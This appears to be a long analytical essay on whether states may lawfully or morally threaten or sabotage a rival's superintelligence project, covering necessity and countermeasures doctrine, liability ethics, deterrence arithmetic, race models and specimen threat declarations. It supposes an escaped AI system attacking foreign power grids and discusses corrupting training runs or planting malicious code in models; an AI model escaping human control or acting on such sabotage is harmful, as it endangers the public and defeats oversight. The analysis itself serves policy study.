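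The draft articles on preventing transboundary harm are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls that the General Assembly only "took note" of them, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) listed no agreement based on them. Some of their content still binds states. In its 2010 judgment on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice treated impact assessment as a requirement of general international law where an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, counts due diligence among the principles that already apply when states develop military AI. A government can therefore cite a legal duty of care when it objects to a reckless project, but the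 articles' detailed timetable is only a recommendation.

### What states did after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some upland farms for more than 25 years because of the fallout. People in other countries had received no warning and had no say in how the Soviet Union built its reactors.

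Governments responded by adopting two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency by September. One requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The other provides for foreign teams to help a stricken state at its request and, on its territory, under its direction. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which followed in 1994, commits states to basic standards and requires them to report to one another on their civil reactors, but it provides no penalties.

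None of these treaties lets a state strike a reactor it considers unsafe. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000, although its design was widely known to be dangerous. Ukraine closed it under an agreement with the G7 and the European Union that included financial help. Lithuania shut down two reactors of a similar type because the European Union made this a condition of membership.

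After Chernobyl, the governments of 1986 had a proven danger, thousands of square miles of contaminated land and a secretive rival to blame, but they did not claim a right to remove the danger by force. A defender of sabotage could reply that Europe survived Chernobyl and had years to bargain over the remaining reactors, and that it would have neither advantage with an uncontrolled superintelligence. This difference is real and may justify a new rule.

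### A right to intervene at sea

States have created such a right for one hazard, oil pollution from ships. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground outside British territorial waters and began leaking oil towards the Cornish coast. After attempts to refloat it failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No government protested. A 1969 convention then allowed coastal states to take action on the high seas against a ship whose accident threatens them with grave and imminent oil pollution. Except in extreme urgency, the coastal state must first consult the country where the ship is registered. Its measures must be proportionate, and it must pay for any damage beyond what was reasonably necessary.

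This is the best precedent for the hazard argument, since Britain used bombs against a danger that nobody intended. It does not extend to attacking a data centre, because the ship lay outside any country's territory, the crew had left, and the oil was already in the water. The convention also exempts warships and other government ships on non-commercial service, so even here states protected their own projects from one another. The precedent does support the idea that states could write a similar treaty for AI. Until they do, a state that sabotages a foreign project for safety reasons will usually be breaking an obligation and will need an excuse.

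### The plea of necessity

Necessity is one possible excuse. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state can plead necessity only if breaking the obligation is the sole way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the state it is aimed at, or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot use the plea if it helped to create the situation, and it may still owe compensation even if the plea succeeds.

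The International Court of Justice applied these conditions in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, but Hungary stopped work in 1989, saying that the project endangered its drinking water and wildlife. The Court accepted that the environment could be an essential interest, and that a distant peril could count as imminent, though only if it was certain and inevitable. It found that Hungary's fears were too uncertain, that Hungary had other ways of dealing with them, such as treating the water, and that Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. The Court added that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

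A state threatening an AI project could easily show that human survival is an essential interest, but showing that the peril is imminent would be much harder. The 2001 prevention articles apply even to an unlikely disaster, whereas the Danube judgment requires near certainty. The Commission's commentary on Article 25 allows some uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. MIRI's officers, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, could plead necessity consistently with their beliefs, but a government that put the risk at 5% would find the plea difficult to make, even if its concern were sensible.

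The other conditions for pleading necessity are also hard to meet. Sabotage is not the only way to prevent the danger while the developing state is still offering inspections or talks. A government that has been racing towards superintelligence has arguably contributed to the situation, since its race is one reason its rival is taking fewer precautions. Necessity also cannot excuse breaking a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not set it aside. The Commission regards the ban on aggression as such a norm, so necessity could not excuse bombing a data centre. Lawyers disagree about whether a very small use of force might fall outside the norm.

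### Countermeasures

The alternative excuse is that the state building the superintelligence broke the law first, and that the threat is a countermeasure. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make the wrongdoer comply with its obligations. Under the International Law Commission's articles, the injured state must first call on the wrongdoer to comply, announce the measure it plans and offer to negotiate, though it may act at once if it urgently needs to protect its rights. The measure must be proportionate to the injury, be reversible as far as possible, and end when the wrongdoer complies. It may not involve the threat or use of force.

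These rules fit the hazard argument awkwardly. A state breaches a duty to prevent a disaster only when the disaster happens, which in this case is too late. Before then, the threatening state can complain only of smaller breaches, such as a refusal to assess the risk or to consult. Its response must be proportionate to those breaches and aimed at correcting them. If the developing state then assesses the risk properly, consults its neighbours and decides to continue the project, the countermeasures must still stop.

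The Danube case shows how strictly judges may treat proportionality. When Hungary abandoned the dams, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river on its own territory and defended this partly as a countermeasure. The Court agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty but found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a river that belonged to both.

| Act of sabotage | Could necessity excuse it? | Could it be a countermeasure? |
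|---|---|---|
| Cutting the project's outside connections for a week | Possibly, if disaster is imminent and nothing milder would work | Possibly, after a breach of duty, a warning and an offer to talk |
| Corrupting a training run that staff can restart from a saved copy | Possibly, on the same conditions | Possibly, if the delay is in proportion to the breach |
| Deleting the only copies of a model's weights | Doubtful, because it may count as force and does lasting damage | Hardly, because nobody can restore them |
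| Bombing the data centre | No | No |

Both excuses work best for mild, temporary interference, which is also the kind least likely to stop a determined project. A longer interruption might do more good but would be harder to defend as proportionate.

### When a company is the source of danger

In many countries a private company would run the project, perhaps against the wishes of some in its own government. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which concerns terrorism, looks useful here. As Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* describes it, the doctrine allows a state to use force against an armed group in another country without that country's consent, if the group has carried out an armed attack and the host government is unwilling or unable to deal with it. Turkey made a similar argument in 1996 when it attacked militants in northern Iraq, which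 Baghdad did not control. The United States relied on the doctrine in 2011 when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. Many governments have never accepted the doctrine.

Applied to AI, the argument would be that a laboratory endangers foreigners and its government won't or can't restrain it. The analogy fails because a company that trains a model has not attacked anyone. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine governs only where a state may exercise a right of self-defence it already has under Article 51.

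The words "unwilling" and "unable" also change meaning when the doctrine is applied to superintelligence. Turkey could point to bases that Iraq had failed to close. The United States and China are both able to close a laboratory, so calling either of them "unwilling" may only mean that it judges the risk differently. If "unable" means that a government cannot guarantee control of a superintelligence, then every government is unable, including the one making the threat. Terranova, who worries about armed groups using AI as a weapon, expects the "unable" test to expose the poorest countries to intervention, since they would have the most trouble stopping such attacks. She would prefer to drop that test from the doctrine.

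The doctrine comes closest to applying after an AI system escapes human control. Suppose the system is attacking foreign power grids from servers that the host government has tried and failed to shut down. Lawyers would still have to decide whether an attack can count as an armed attack when no person or group is carrying it out. But the host government would probably consent to foreign help, which would make the doctrine unnecessary.

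### Force against people who mean no harm

The law does not settle the moral question here either. Philosophers agree that a person may use force against a murderer, but disagree about using it against someone who threatens a life innocently. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a villain pushing a fat man off a cliff towards a sunbather, who can save herself only by deflecting him to his death. Thomson thought the sunbather may do so because the man would otherwise violate her right not to be killed, even though he has done nothing wrong. Michael Otsuka replied in *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994) that the falling man is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander, whom she may not kill to save herself.

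Unlike falling bodies, AI developers choose what they do. A closer case is the careful driver in Jeff McMahan's *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), whose well-maintained car veers towards a pedestrian through bad luck. McMahan argues that the driver is liable to defensive force, meaning that such force would not wrong him, because he chose an activity that he knew carried a small risk to others. Jonathan Quong disagrees in *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020). He holds that people become liable by treating others as if they lacked rights, which careful drivers do not do.

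Most developers of superintelligence would be in a worse position than the careful driver. The risk from a recursion could be far larger than the risk from a car, and foreigners have not accepted it in return for being allowed to impose similar risks. Several heads of AI companies have said publicly that the technology could destroy humanity. Someone who knowingly imposes a grave risk on others without adequate reason is reckless, and both McMahan and Quong could hold a reckless developer liable. The developer's best defence is that somebody less careful would otherwise build superintelligence first. This is a real reason if it is true, but every laboratory can claim it and not all of them can be right.

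Liability belongs to individuals, however, and a missile aimed at the executives who approved recursive self-improvement could also kill the night cleaners. An attack could also harm patients at a hospital that keeps its records on the same servers. Because these people aren't responsible for the danger, the attacker needs a lesser-evil justification, which permits harming innocent people only to prevent something far worse. Even when the aim is to prevent human extinction, the calculation has to include the harm the attack might cause. Suppose a project carries a 0.2% risk of killing eight billion people, or 16 million expected deaths. If rival laboratories carry on, destroying the project might prevent only a tenth of those, or 1.6 million. A 1% chance that the attack starts a nuclear war killing 500 million people would add 5 million expected deaths.

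Cyber sabotage that destroys a training run is much easier to defend, because the loss falls mainly on the company that created the danger. Robert Nozick suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may prohibit activities that are too risky to others, but should compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. On this view, a country that gave up advanced AI for everyone's safety might deserve a share of the benefits when the technology became safe, a condition that few advocates of sabotage mention.

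### A danger the developer shares

The developer's own exposure to the danger affects the moral case. A company whose founders live next to their data centre is not using foreigners as expendable test subjects. An accuser also has to explain why the founders would misjudge a risk to their own lives. Competition, wishful thinking and the prospect of enormous wealth are plausible explanations, but the accuser needs evidence that they influenced these particular people.

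Sharing the danger does not help the developer on the question of consent, because a developer can accept a risk for itself but not for others. A drunk driver also endangers himself, yet pedestrians have no less reason to complain.

The shared hazard can even strengthen the case for stopping the project, because stopping it would also protect the developing state's citizens, many of whom never agreed to the risk either. But a foreign government should be wary of this argument. If those citizens have openly debated the project and voted to continue, a government that destroys it for their own good is overruling them about their own safety. That government can still object on behalf of its own people. The argument also fails for the engineers an airstrike would kill, since they would exchange a small chance of dying in a disaster for near-certain death in the attack.

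### Answering to an institution

The best-known attempt to justify preventive force is *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane. They argued that such force can be justified, but only within a rule-governed institution that takes the decision away from the state that wants to attack. That state would first have to present its evidence to other states. It would also have to agree in advance to an impartial investigation afterwards, and to penalties if its claims turned out to be false. States that had blocked a justified attack would be accountable too. If the Security Council failed to act, the state could appeal to a coalition of democracies.

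Accountability after an attack would discourage a government from inventing a danger, which is a serious worry when it would gain from wrecking a competitor. But investigators could not confirm that an AI would have escaped without the attack, the way weapons inspectors can confirm whether a country has hidden weapons. They could judge from the project's records whether the fear had been reasonable, if the attack had not destroyed them. The fallback body, a coalition of democracies, is another weakness, since China would hardly regard it as impartial about a Chinese project.

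A deeper objection is that better procedures improve a judgement without making anyone liable to attack. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply in the same journal, offers a moral critique of the whole proposal. The liability objection is stronger against the aggression argument, where the target may never have intended to attack, than against the argument for threatening a project already running a dangerous recursion, because that project's developers are imposing a risk now, even if the harm comes later.

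*Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, a later paper by Buchanan and Keohane, discusses the Security Council's legitimacy and proposes that a vulnerable democracy could authorise others in advance to intervene if violence broke out. Members of an AI treaty could likewise consent beforehand to specified interference with any project on their territory that crossed an agreed line, such as an unsupervised recursion. Valid consent removes the legal wrong, so members would not have to justify the interference on grounds of necessity or as a countermeasure. Great powers would be reluctant to sign such a treaty, but it is the only arrangement considered here under which other states could lawfully stop a state's project without the Security Council's approval.

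### One state as everyone's judge

John Locke thought it unreasonable for people to judge their own cases, because self-love makes them partial. A state that claims self-defence already judges its own case. A state that sabotages a rival's project for humanity's sake judges everyone's case, including the rival's. This is the mistake the hazard argument is most prone to. Even if the danger is real and the government sincere, nobody has asked it to decide how much risk the world should accept.

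A mistaken attack becomes more likely as more states claim the right to act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose ten states are watching a safe project, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it must be stopped. If any of them may act alone, the chance of a mistaken attack is about 40%. The hazard argument is especially vulnerable to this problem because it gives every endangered state the same complaint.

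In a true emergency, a government facing an intelligence recursion may have to use its own judgement, because no world court could rule on the matter within a week. We can still distinguish a government that has been forced to judge for itself from one that wants to.

The easiest way to test a government's claim of shared hazard is to check whether it applies the same rule at home. If it calls recursive self-improvement intolerable abroad but pursues it at home "under proper supervision", it has made itself the judge of what supervision is proper. A government mainly worried about safety would also have asked for a risk assessment, given its reasons in writing and offered inspections on equal terms long before it planned any sabotage. It would be willing to show its evidence to neutral scientists, perhaps in confidence, and to say what safeguards would satisfy it.

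The views of third countries are harder to fake. Brazil and Indonesia would suffer from an escaped superintelligence as much as the United States or China, but would gain less from destroying a rival's project. The threatening state has some claim to be acting for others if such countries have examined the evidence and want the project stopped, but not if it never consulted them or went ahead after they objected.

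## Working out which danger a project poses, with numbers

A state that fears both domination and loss of control can still work out how much of its danger comes from each. Let p be the chance that the developers lose control of their system, and d the chance that, if they keep control, their state uses it to dominate others. Let L be the harm that loss of control would do to the threatening state, and D the harm of being dominated. The danger to the threatening state is then

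pL + (1 − p)dD

Here pL is the danger from loss of control, and the rest is the danger of domination. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates, and use a scale where 100 is the destruction of the threatening state.

Suppose loss of control would destroy the threatening state (L = 100), domination would be terrible but survivable (D = 60), and d is 50%. If p is 30%, loss of control contributes 30 and domination 21, for a total danger of 51. If the developer then adopts better safeguards and cuts p to 5%, loss of control contributes only 5 and domination 28.5, so the total falls to 33.5. The aggression argument now fits the project better than the hazard argument, although nobody's intentions have changed.

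The developing state could instead share control with its rivals, cutting d from 50% to 10%. With p still at 30%, the danger would fall from 51 to 34.2, about as large a drop as the safeguards produced. Making both concessions would lower it to 10.7, a larger drop than the two separate reductions added together, because sharing control matters more when the system is likely to stay under control.

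Suppose that domination would be as bad as destruction (D = 100) and certain to follow if the developer kept control (d = 1). The danger is 100 whatever p is, so the developer cannot answer the threat by making its project safer. Advocates of MAIM come close to this position, since they treat both outcomes as threats to survival. A government that thought subjection worse than destruction would even consider a safer project more dangerous. Delaney doubts that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, which gives a nuclear power a reason to set d well below 1.

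### When a developer should stop without being threatened

The developing state has its own calculation to make. If it gains G from success and loses L if control fails, going on is worth

(1 − p)G − pL

With G = 50 and L = 100, this comes to zero when p is one in three. If p is higher, a developer that accepts the estimate should stop even if nobody threatens it. The break-even point is G/(G + L), so it rises with the prize. A government that valued world power at 200 would go on until p reached two in three.

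This assumes that the developer loses nothing by stopping, which is not true if the threatening state has a project of its own. If stopping left a 20% chance that the threatening state's project would destroy or subjugate the developer, stopping would be worth −20, and the developer would accept a p of up to 47%. A threatening state that runs its own project therefore gives its rival a reason to take more risk.

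### Whether sabotage costs enough to deter

At p = 20%, the project is worth 20 to the developer. Suppose sabotage would succeed 80% of the time and the developer would lose only the project. Continuing is then worth 4, which is still better than the 0 it would get by stopping. Even if sabotage succeeded 99% of the time, continuing would be worth 0.2. A threat to take away only the project therefore cannot make continuing worse than stopping.

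Rehman and colleagues raised this objection, and David Abecassis makes the same point. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists conditions for deterrence, including that the threat must outweigh whatever the target stands to gain.

To deter this developer, successful sabotage has to cost it more than 5 on top of the project. The figure depends heavily on p:

| Chance of losing control | Worth of going on, no threat | Worth of going on, under threat | Added cost needed to deter |
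|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.5 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| 10% | 35 | 7 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| 30% | 5 | 1 | 1.3 |

A reckless project is easy to deter if its owner knows it is reckless. Deterring a careful one takes a much heavier penalty, and the remaining complaint against it is mostly about domination.

The added cost can be the developer's own spending rather than a punishment. If the developer spends another 6 on chips and electricity before the sabotage, and would have saved that money by stopping, the threat is already sufficient. This favours striking late, but Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes can then prevent the attack. The 80% success rate would therefore fall just as the developer's spending peaked.

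Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, partly because the escalation ladder makes the developer consider losses beyond the current project. Those losses could supply the missing 5, but the threatening state would then have to justify the more severe steps as well.

They also argue that a rival would have to spend heavily on hardening its project, leaving less for research. Suppose hardening costs 6 and halves the success rate of sabotage to 40%. Continuing with a hardened project is then worth 6 after that cost, so the developer does so. If hardening costs 10, the developer does better to continue without it, which is worth 4. The cost of hardening can slow a project down, but it cannot deter a developer who can choose not to harden.

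Hendrycks and Khoja's best point is that a threat can steer a developer towards safer methods. For example, a slower method with a p of only 5% and a gain of 20 would be worth 14. Without a threat, the developer prefers the fast method, which is worth 20. If the rival threatens only the fast method, its worth falls to 4 and the developer switches, even though it would lose only the fast project to sabotage. For a threatening state with the original values of D and d, the switch lowers the danger from 44 to 33.5. For a state that considers both outcomes equally fatal, the danger remains 100, unless the slower pace gives it time to catch up. So Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to the RAND objection when the threatening state fears loss of control, but a much weaker one when it fears domination.

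### The Manhattan Trap

The case for an American crash programme rests on the assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing is self-defeating. They argue that a state would have to get past three dangers to win: a war with a rival that tries to stop the project, loss of control over the system, and a seizure of power at home by whoever controls it.

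They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that it is more likely if superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage. Such a system would have to outclass every army and every competing AI, which probably requires extremely rapid progress. That pace would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system. If they are right, p and d tend to rise together. For example, a slow project with a p of 5% and a d of 10% would pose a danger of 10.7, while a fast one with a p of 30% and a d of 90% would pose a danger of 67.8.

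The danger at home reduces what the developing state gains. A company or faction that could overpower foreign armies could also carry out a coup. If that possibility lowered the gain from 50 to 30, a project with a p of 20% would be worth 4 instead of 20, and the break-even point would fall from 33% to 23%.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The developer might hide its progress, which they think unlikely given the data centres involved. Or rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

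They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. It is more often compared to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, which supports their view that verification need not be perfect. But this threshold depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be more than 50%.

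Another of their examples shows how a state might race anyway. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it builds. They propose a treaty with enough verification to lower that 20% chance. They doubt that the treaty would need a promise of airstrikes, because the prospect of war might be enough to enforce it. Their case for cooperation therefore relies on some of the same fear as MAIM.

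There is little evidence about which of the two dangers would lead a government to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up in an AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Its designers expected a lagging state to feel justified because deployment of the system could threaten the existence of states not allied with the deployer. This sounds like fear of domination, since an escaped system would threaten allies as well. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants who thought that AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, though not necessarily an attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about loss of control, in which one of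 the players' main needs was to find out who was behind the attack. The two exercises used different scenarios, so they cannot show which fear would prevail in a government that felt both.

### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, do not assume that the race is either kind of dilemma. They work out what would make it one or the other. Two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The country that does so receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost, c, which covers loss of control but also misuse and conflict between great powers. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below 50%,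 of getting there first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. For example, suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 30%. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 12. If c is below 12, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is above 12, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the countries have to coordinate. However large c is, a country whose rival accelerates does better to accelerate too, because both already bear all of c. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the risk.

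In a longer version, the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI, and they earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose c is 6, so that racing alone offers a net gain of 6 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint holds when a country earns at least 0.67 more per round at the steadier pace than by racing alone. If the chance is 50%, the country has to earn at least 6 more. A truce that works while AGI is distant may therefore fail as AGI gets closer.

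In a later model, a state can stop even if its rival doesn't. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a state which races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. They compare the harm from that catastrophe with the value of a safe win. If two evenly matched states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, and the winner takes everything, their formulas imply that each will pause alongside the other once the harm is about 1.6 times the value of winning. Each will pause alone only if the harm is about 8.9 times that value. The developer in the worked example, with G = 50 and L = 100, has a ratio of 2, so it would stop only if it trusted its rival to stop as well. When one state is well ahead, the leader may pause because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

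In both models, restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe but leaves each state with an even chance of coming second. One country still develops AGI when both keep to RAND's baseline, and one state still wins in Roussel and colleagues' model when both pause. Katzke and Futerman use "cooperation" to mean that nobody builds superintelligence, which would remove both dangers.

In the models, losing the race also means missing a prize, which is milder than being conquered. If a state regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a catastrophe, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that it should race, because a catastrophe would leave it no worse off than defeat. A state that makes threats because it considers both outcomes fatal therefore also has a strong reason to race.

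Neither model lets a state attack its rival's project. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, includes that option and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, although cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike worsens the outcome, while adding shared existential risks, such as misalignment, could create the conditions for cooperation. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for the United States and China. On the whole, the models support cooperation when states mainly fear loss of control, and racing or sabotage when they mainly fear each other.

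### When the two states disagree about p

Experts disagree widely about the chance of losing control, so two governments may well disagree too. Suppose D and d keep their original values, and the developing state puts p at 5% while the threatening state puts it at 40%. The developing state thinks its project is worth 42.5 to itself and poses a danger of 33.5 to its rival. The threatening state puts the danger at 58 and thinks the project is worth −10 even to the developer, so it expects a sensible government to stop.

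When the work continues, the threatening state may conclude that the developer wants a bigger gain than it admits. Only a gain above about 67 would make a 40% risk worth taking, and world domination might be such a gain. A disagreement about engineering then becomes an accusation of aggression. The threatening state will also misjudge its threat. It thinks the developer needs no added penalty to stop, but a developer who believes the risk is 5% would need a penalty above 10.6.

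If joint testing persuaded both governments that p was 20%, the threatening state would put the danger at 44, and the penalty needed to deter the developer would fall by half, to 5. If the tests instead showed that the developer's estimate of 5% was right, the threatening state's remaining complaint would be mostly about domination.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards alike, and list this assumption among the limits of their model. Roussel and colleagues also leave differing beliefs to later work. They argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people now take the danger more seriously, and cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, American opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. Much of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain. If alarm rises in only one of the rival states, their estimates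 of p move further apart.

### War, error and third states

The formula for danger leaves out the war that sabotage might start. At p = 20%, the project poses a danger of 44, and sabotage that works 80% of the time removes about 35 of that. If a war would destroy the threatening state, a harm of 100, sabotage makes sense only if the chance of war is below 35%. Even that limit is too high, because sabotage usually delays a project rather than ending it. If successful sabotage removed only a quarter of the danger, the limit would be about 9%. A government that considered both outcomes fatal and expected sabotage to end the danger for good could persuade itself to accept an 80% chance of a war that would destroy it.

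A war could also start before anyone carried out a threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Wildeford notes that MAIM assumes China would rather risk war than be dominated, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight. If both would rather fight, the threat leads to war instead of making it unnecessary.

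Mistakes also weaken deterrence. If progress is as hard to observe as AI Frontiers argues, a threatening state might sabotage a rival that had already stopped. Suppose the chance of this is 30%, and mistaken sabotage would impose the same added cost as a justified attack. Because stopping would no longer guarantee safety from attack, the added cost needed to deter a developer with a p of 20% would rise from 5 to 8. If a government made its penalties harsher in response, its mistakes would also do more damage.

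Third states also complicate the calculation. More of them may start projects, and Roussel and colleagues expect that this would make a pause rational in fewer situations. Those without projects may weigh the two dangers differently. A country that already cannot resist the great powers might put the harm of domination by a new one at 20 rather than 60. If the developer cut p from 30% to 5%, this country's danger would fall from 37 to 14.5, a drop of about 60%, while the threatening state's would fall by only about a third. The third country might support a demand for better safeguards but, once the developer had met it, see little reason to risk a war over the remaining danger.

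## Matching the threat to its justification

A government's complaint about a rival's project should determine what its threat demands, whom the threat binds and what would end it. Complaints of aggression and of shared hazard lead to different answers on nearly every point.

| Part of the threat | Complaint: a bid for dominance | Complaint: a shared hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A lead that rivals could not resist, together with hostile conduct | An unsafe step, such as an unsupervised intelligence recursion, whoever takes it |
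| Demand | Keep rough parity, share control or renounce the lead | Halt until outsiders have checked the safeguards |
| Penalty | Whatever keeps the developing state from using the system against others | An interruption that does not make the system harder to control |
| Whom it binds | The rival, and the threatening state too if it pulls ahead | Every project, starting with the threatening state's own |
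| What ends it | The lead closes, or rivals gain a real say over the system | Neutral experts accept the safeguards |
| Who may join | States that would have to submit | Any state, including the developing state and its allies |
| Help on offer | Security guarantees, trade, a promise not to seek a lead | Safety research, joint testing, other work for researchers |
| How the target will probably read it | As an attempt to hold it back | As sincere if the threatening state has stopped too, and otherwise as a pretext |

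### How the complaint shapes the threat

A government that uses a rival's lead as its trigger for action has to measure both its own programme and the rival's. If the trigger is a two-year lead, the rival could reach it without doing anything new, because the threatening state's laboratories made slow progress. An unsafe step is a fairer trigger, because the rival can choose not to take it.

Both triggers are hard to observe. AI Frontiers warns that spies who count chips and data centres may miss better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Spies may also see a threat where there is none, since a government that stockpiles chips may only be planning a national cloud-computing service. A state watching for an unsafe step at least has the narrower task of determining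 whether people still direct the research.

The complaint also affects which kinds of sabotage make sense. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, to stop the United States from trusting its own models with sensitive work. This suits a complaint about dominance, because it could keep the system out of military use without killing anybody. Planting the code would be a perverse response to the risk of losing control, because it adds a hidden fault to a system whose behaviour is already hard to predict. Stealing a copy of the model also suits a state afraid of domination, because it narrows the lead, but it creates another site from which the system could escape.

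The developing state's allies may expect to benefit from its dominance, so they have little reason to join a threat meant to prevent it. An escaped system would endanger them too, so they have a reason to join a threat based on shared hazard. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) presents its proposed treaty as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common danger. Because the common danger is a technology and not a country, the coalition can try to recruit the state it is threatening.

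A state that fears a shared hazard can help its rival comply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty with commentary, mentions the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. A similar body could employ AI researchers during a halt. A state that fears domination has to be more careful about what it shares, because better safety methods would make a rival's system a more dependable weapon.

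The reason given for a threat also affects how easily the target can comply without embarrassment. Delaney notes that an American government that gave in to sabotage might not have to say so, because it could attribute the slowdown to its own worries about safety. That explanation comes easily if the threat was about safety, but a government publicly accused of aggression by a rival can hardly comply without seeming to admit guilt.

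### Two specimen declarations

Suppose the developing state has put its leading project under military command, shut foreigners out of it and announced that it will soon begin an intelligence recursion. A government that mainly feared domination might declare:

> We will not accept a lead in AI that would leave our country unable to resist yours. Your armed forces now command your leading project, and you have closed it to other countries. We will disable it unless you either give us equal access to the system and a veto over its military use, or hold its capabilities to a level we can match. We accept the same limit on our own projects. If you meet either condition, we will withdraw this warning publicly.

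A government that mainly feared loss of control might declare:

> An unsupervised intelligence recursion endangers every country, including the one that runs it. We have stopped this work in our own laboratories and invite your inspectors to check. If you begin it and refuse to pause for a joint safety review, we will interrupt it, starting with the mildest means likely to work. We will stop interfering when you pause. If neutral scientists find your safeguards adequate, you may continue, and we may resume on the same terms. Any state may join this declaration, and we will share our safety research with all who do.

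The developing state might respond by trying to show that its project is safe. Suppose it admits neutral scientists, who spend three months inside and conclude that the system is very unlikely to escape. The government that issued the safety declaration must then withdraw its threat, even though its rival will end up with a powerful system that works. The government that issued the dominance declaration has no new reason to withdraw, since a safer project may still leave it facing domination, as the worked example showed. Because the scientists' conclusion is a judgement, the safety declaration should name the reviewers and the standard in advance, so that the threatening state cannot keep asking for more tests.

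If the developing state offers to share the system instead, the value of the offer depends on what it shares. A login that it can cancel at any time gives its rival very little. A copy of the weights, together with enough chips to run them, comes close to parity and would satisfy the dominance declaration. But it would make matters worse under the safety declaration, because two governments could run the recursion and both would have to guard the weights. A better offer is to keep the system at one site and give each government a veto over what it does. This addresses the complaint about dominance without spreading the hazard, and it lets the threatening state's scientists study the system, which may also help settle the question of safety.

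The developing state might also accuse the threatening state of running a recursion in its own laboratory. If it is, the threatening government has broken the rule in its own safety declaration and must either stop the work or drop the threat. If it has stopped, it can open the laboratory to inspection to show that the accusation is false.

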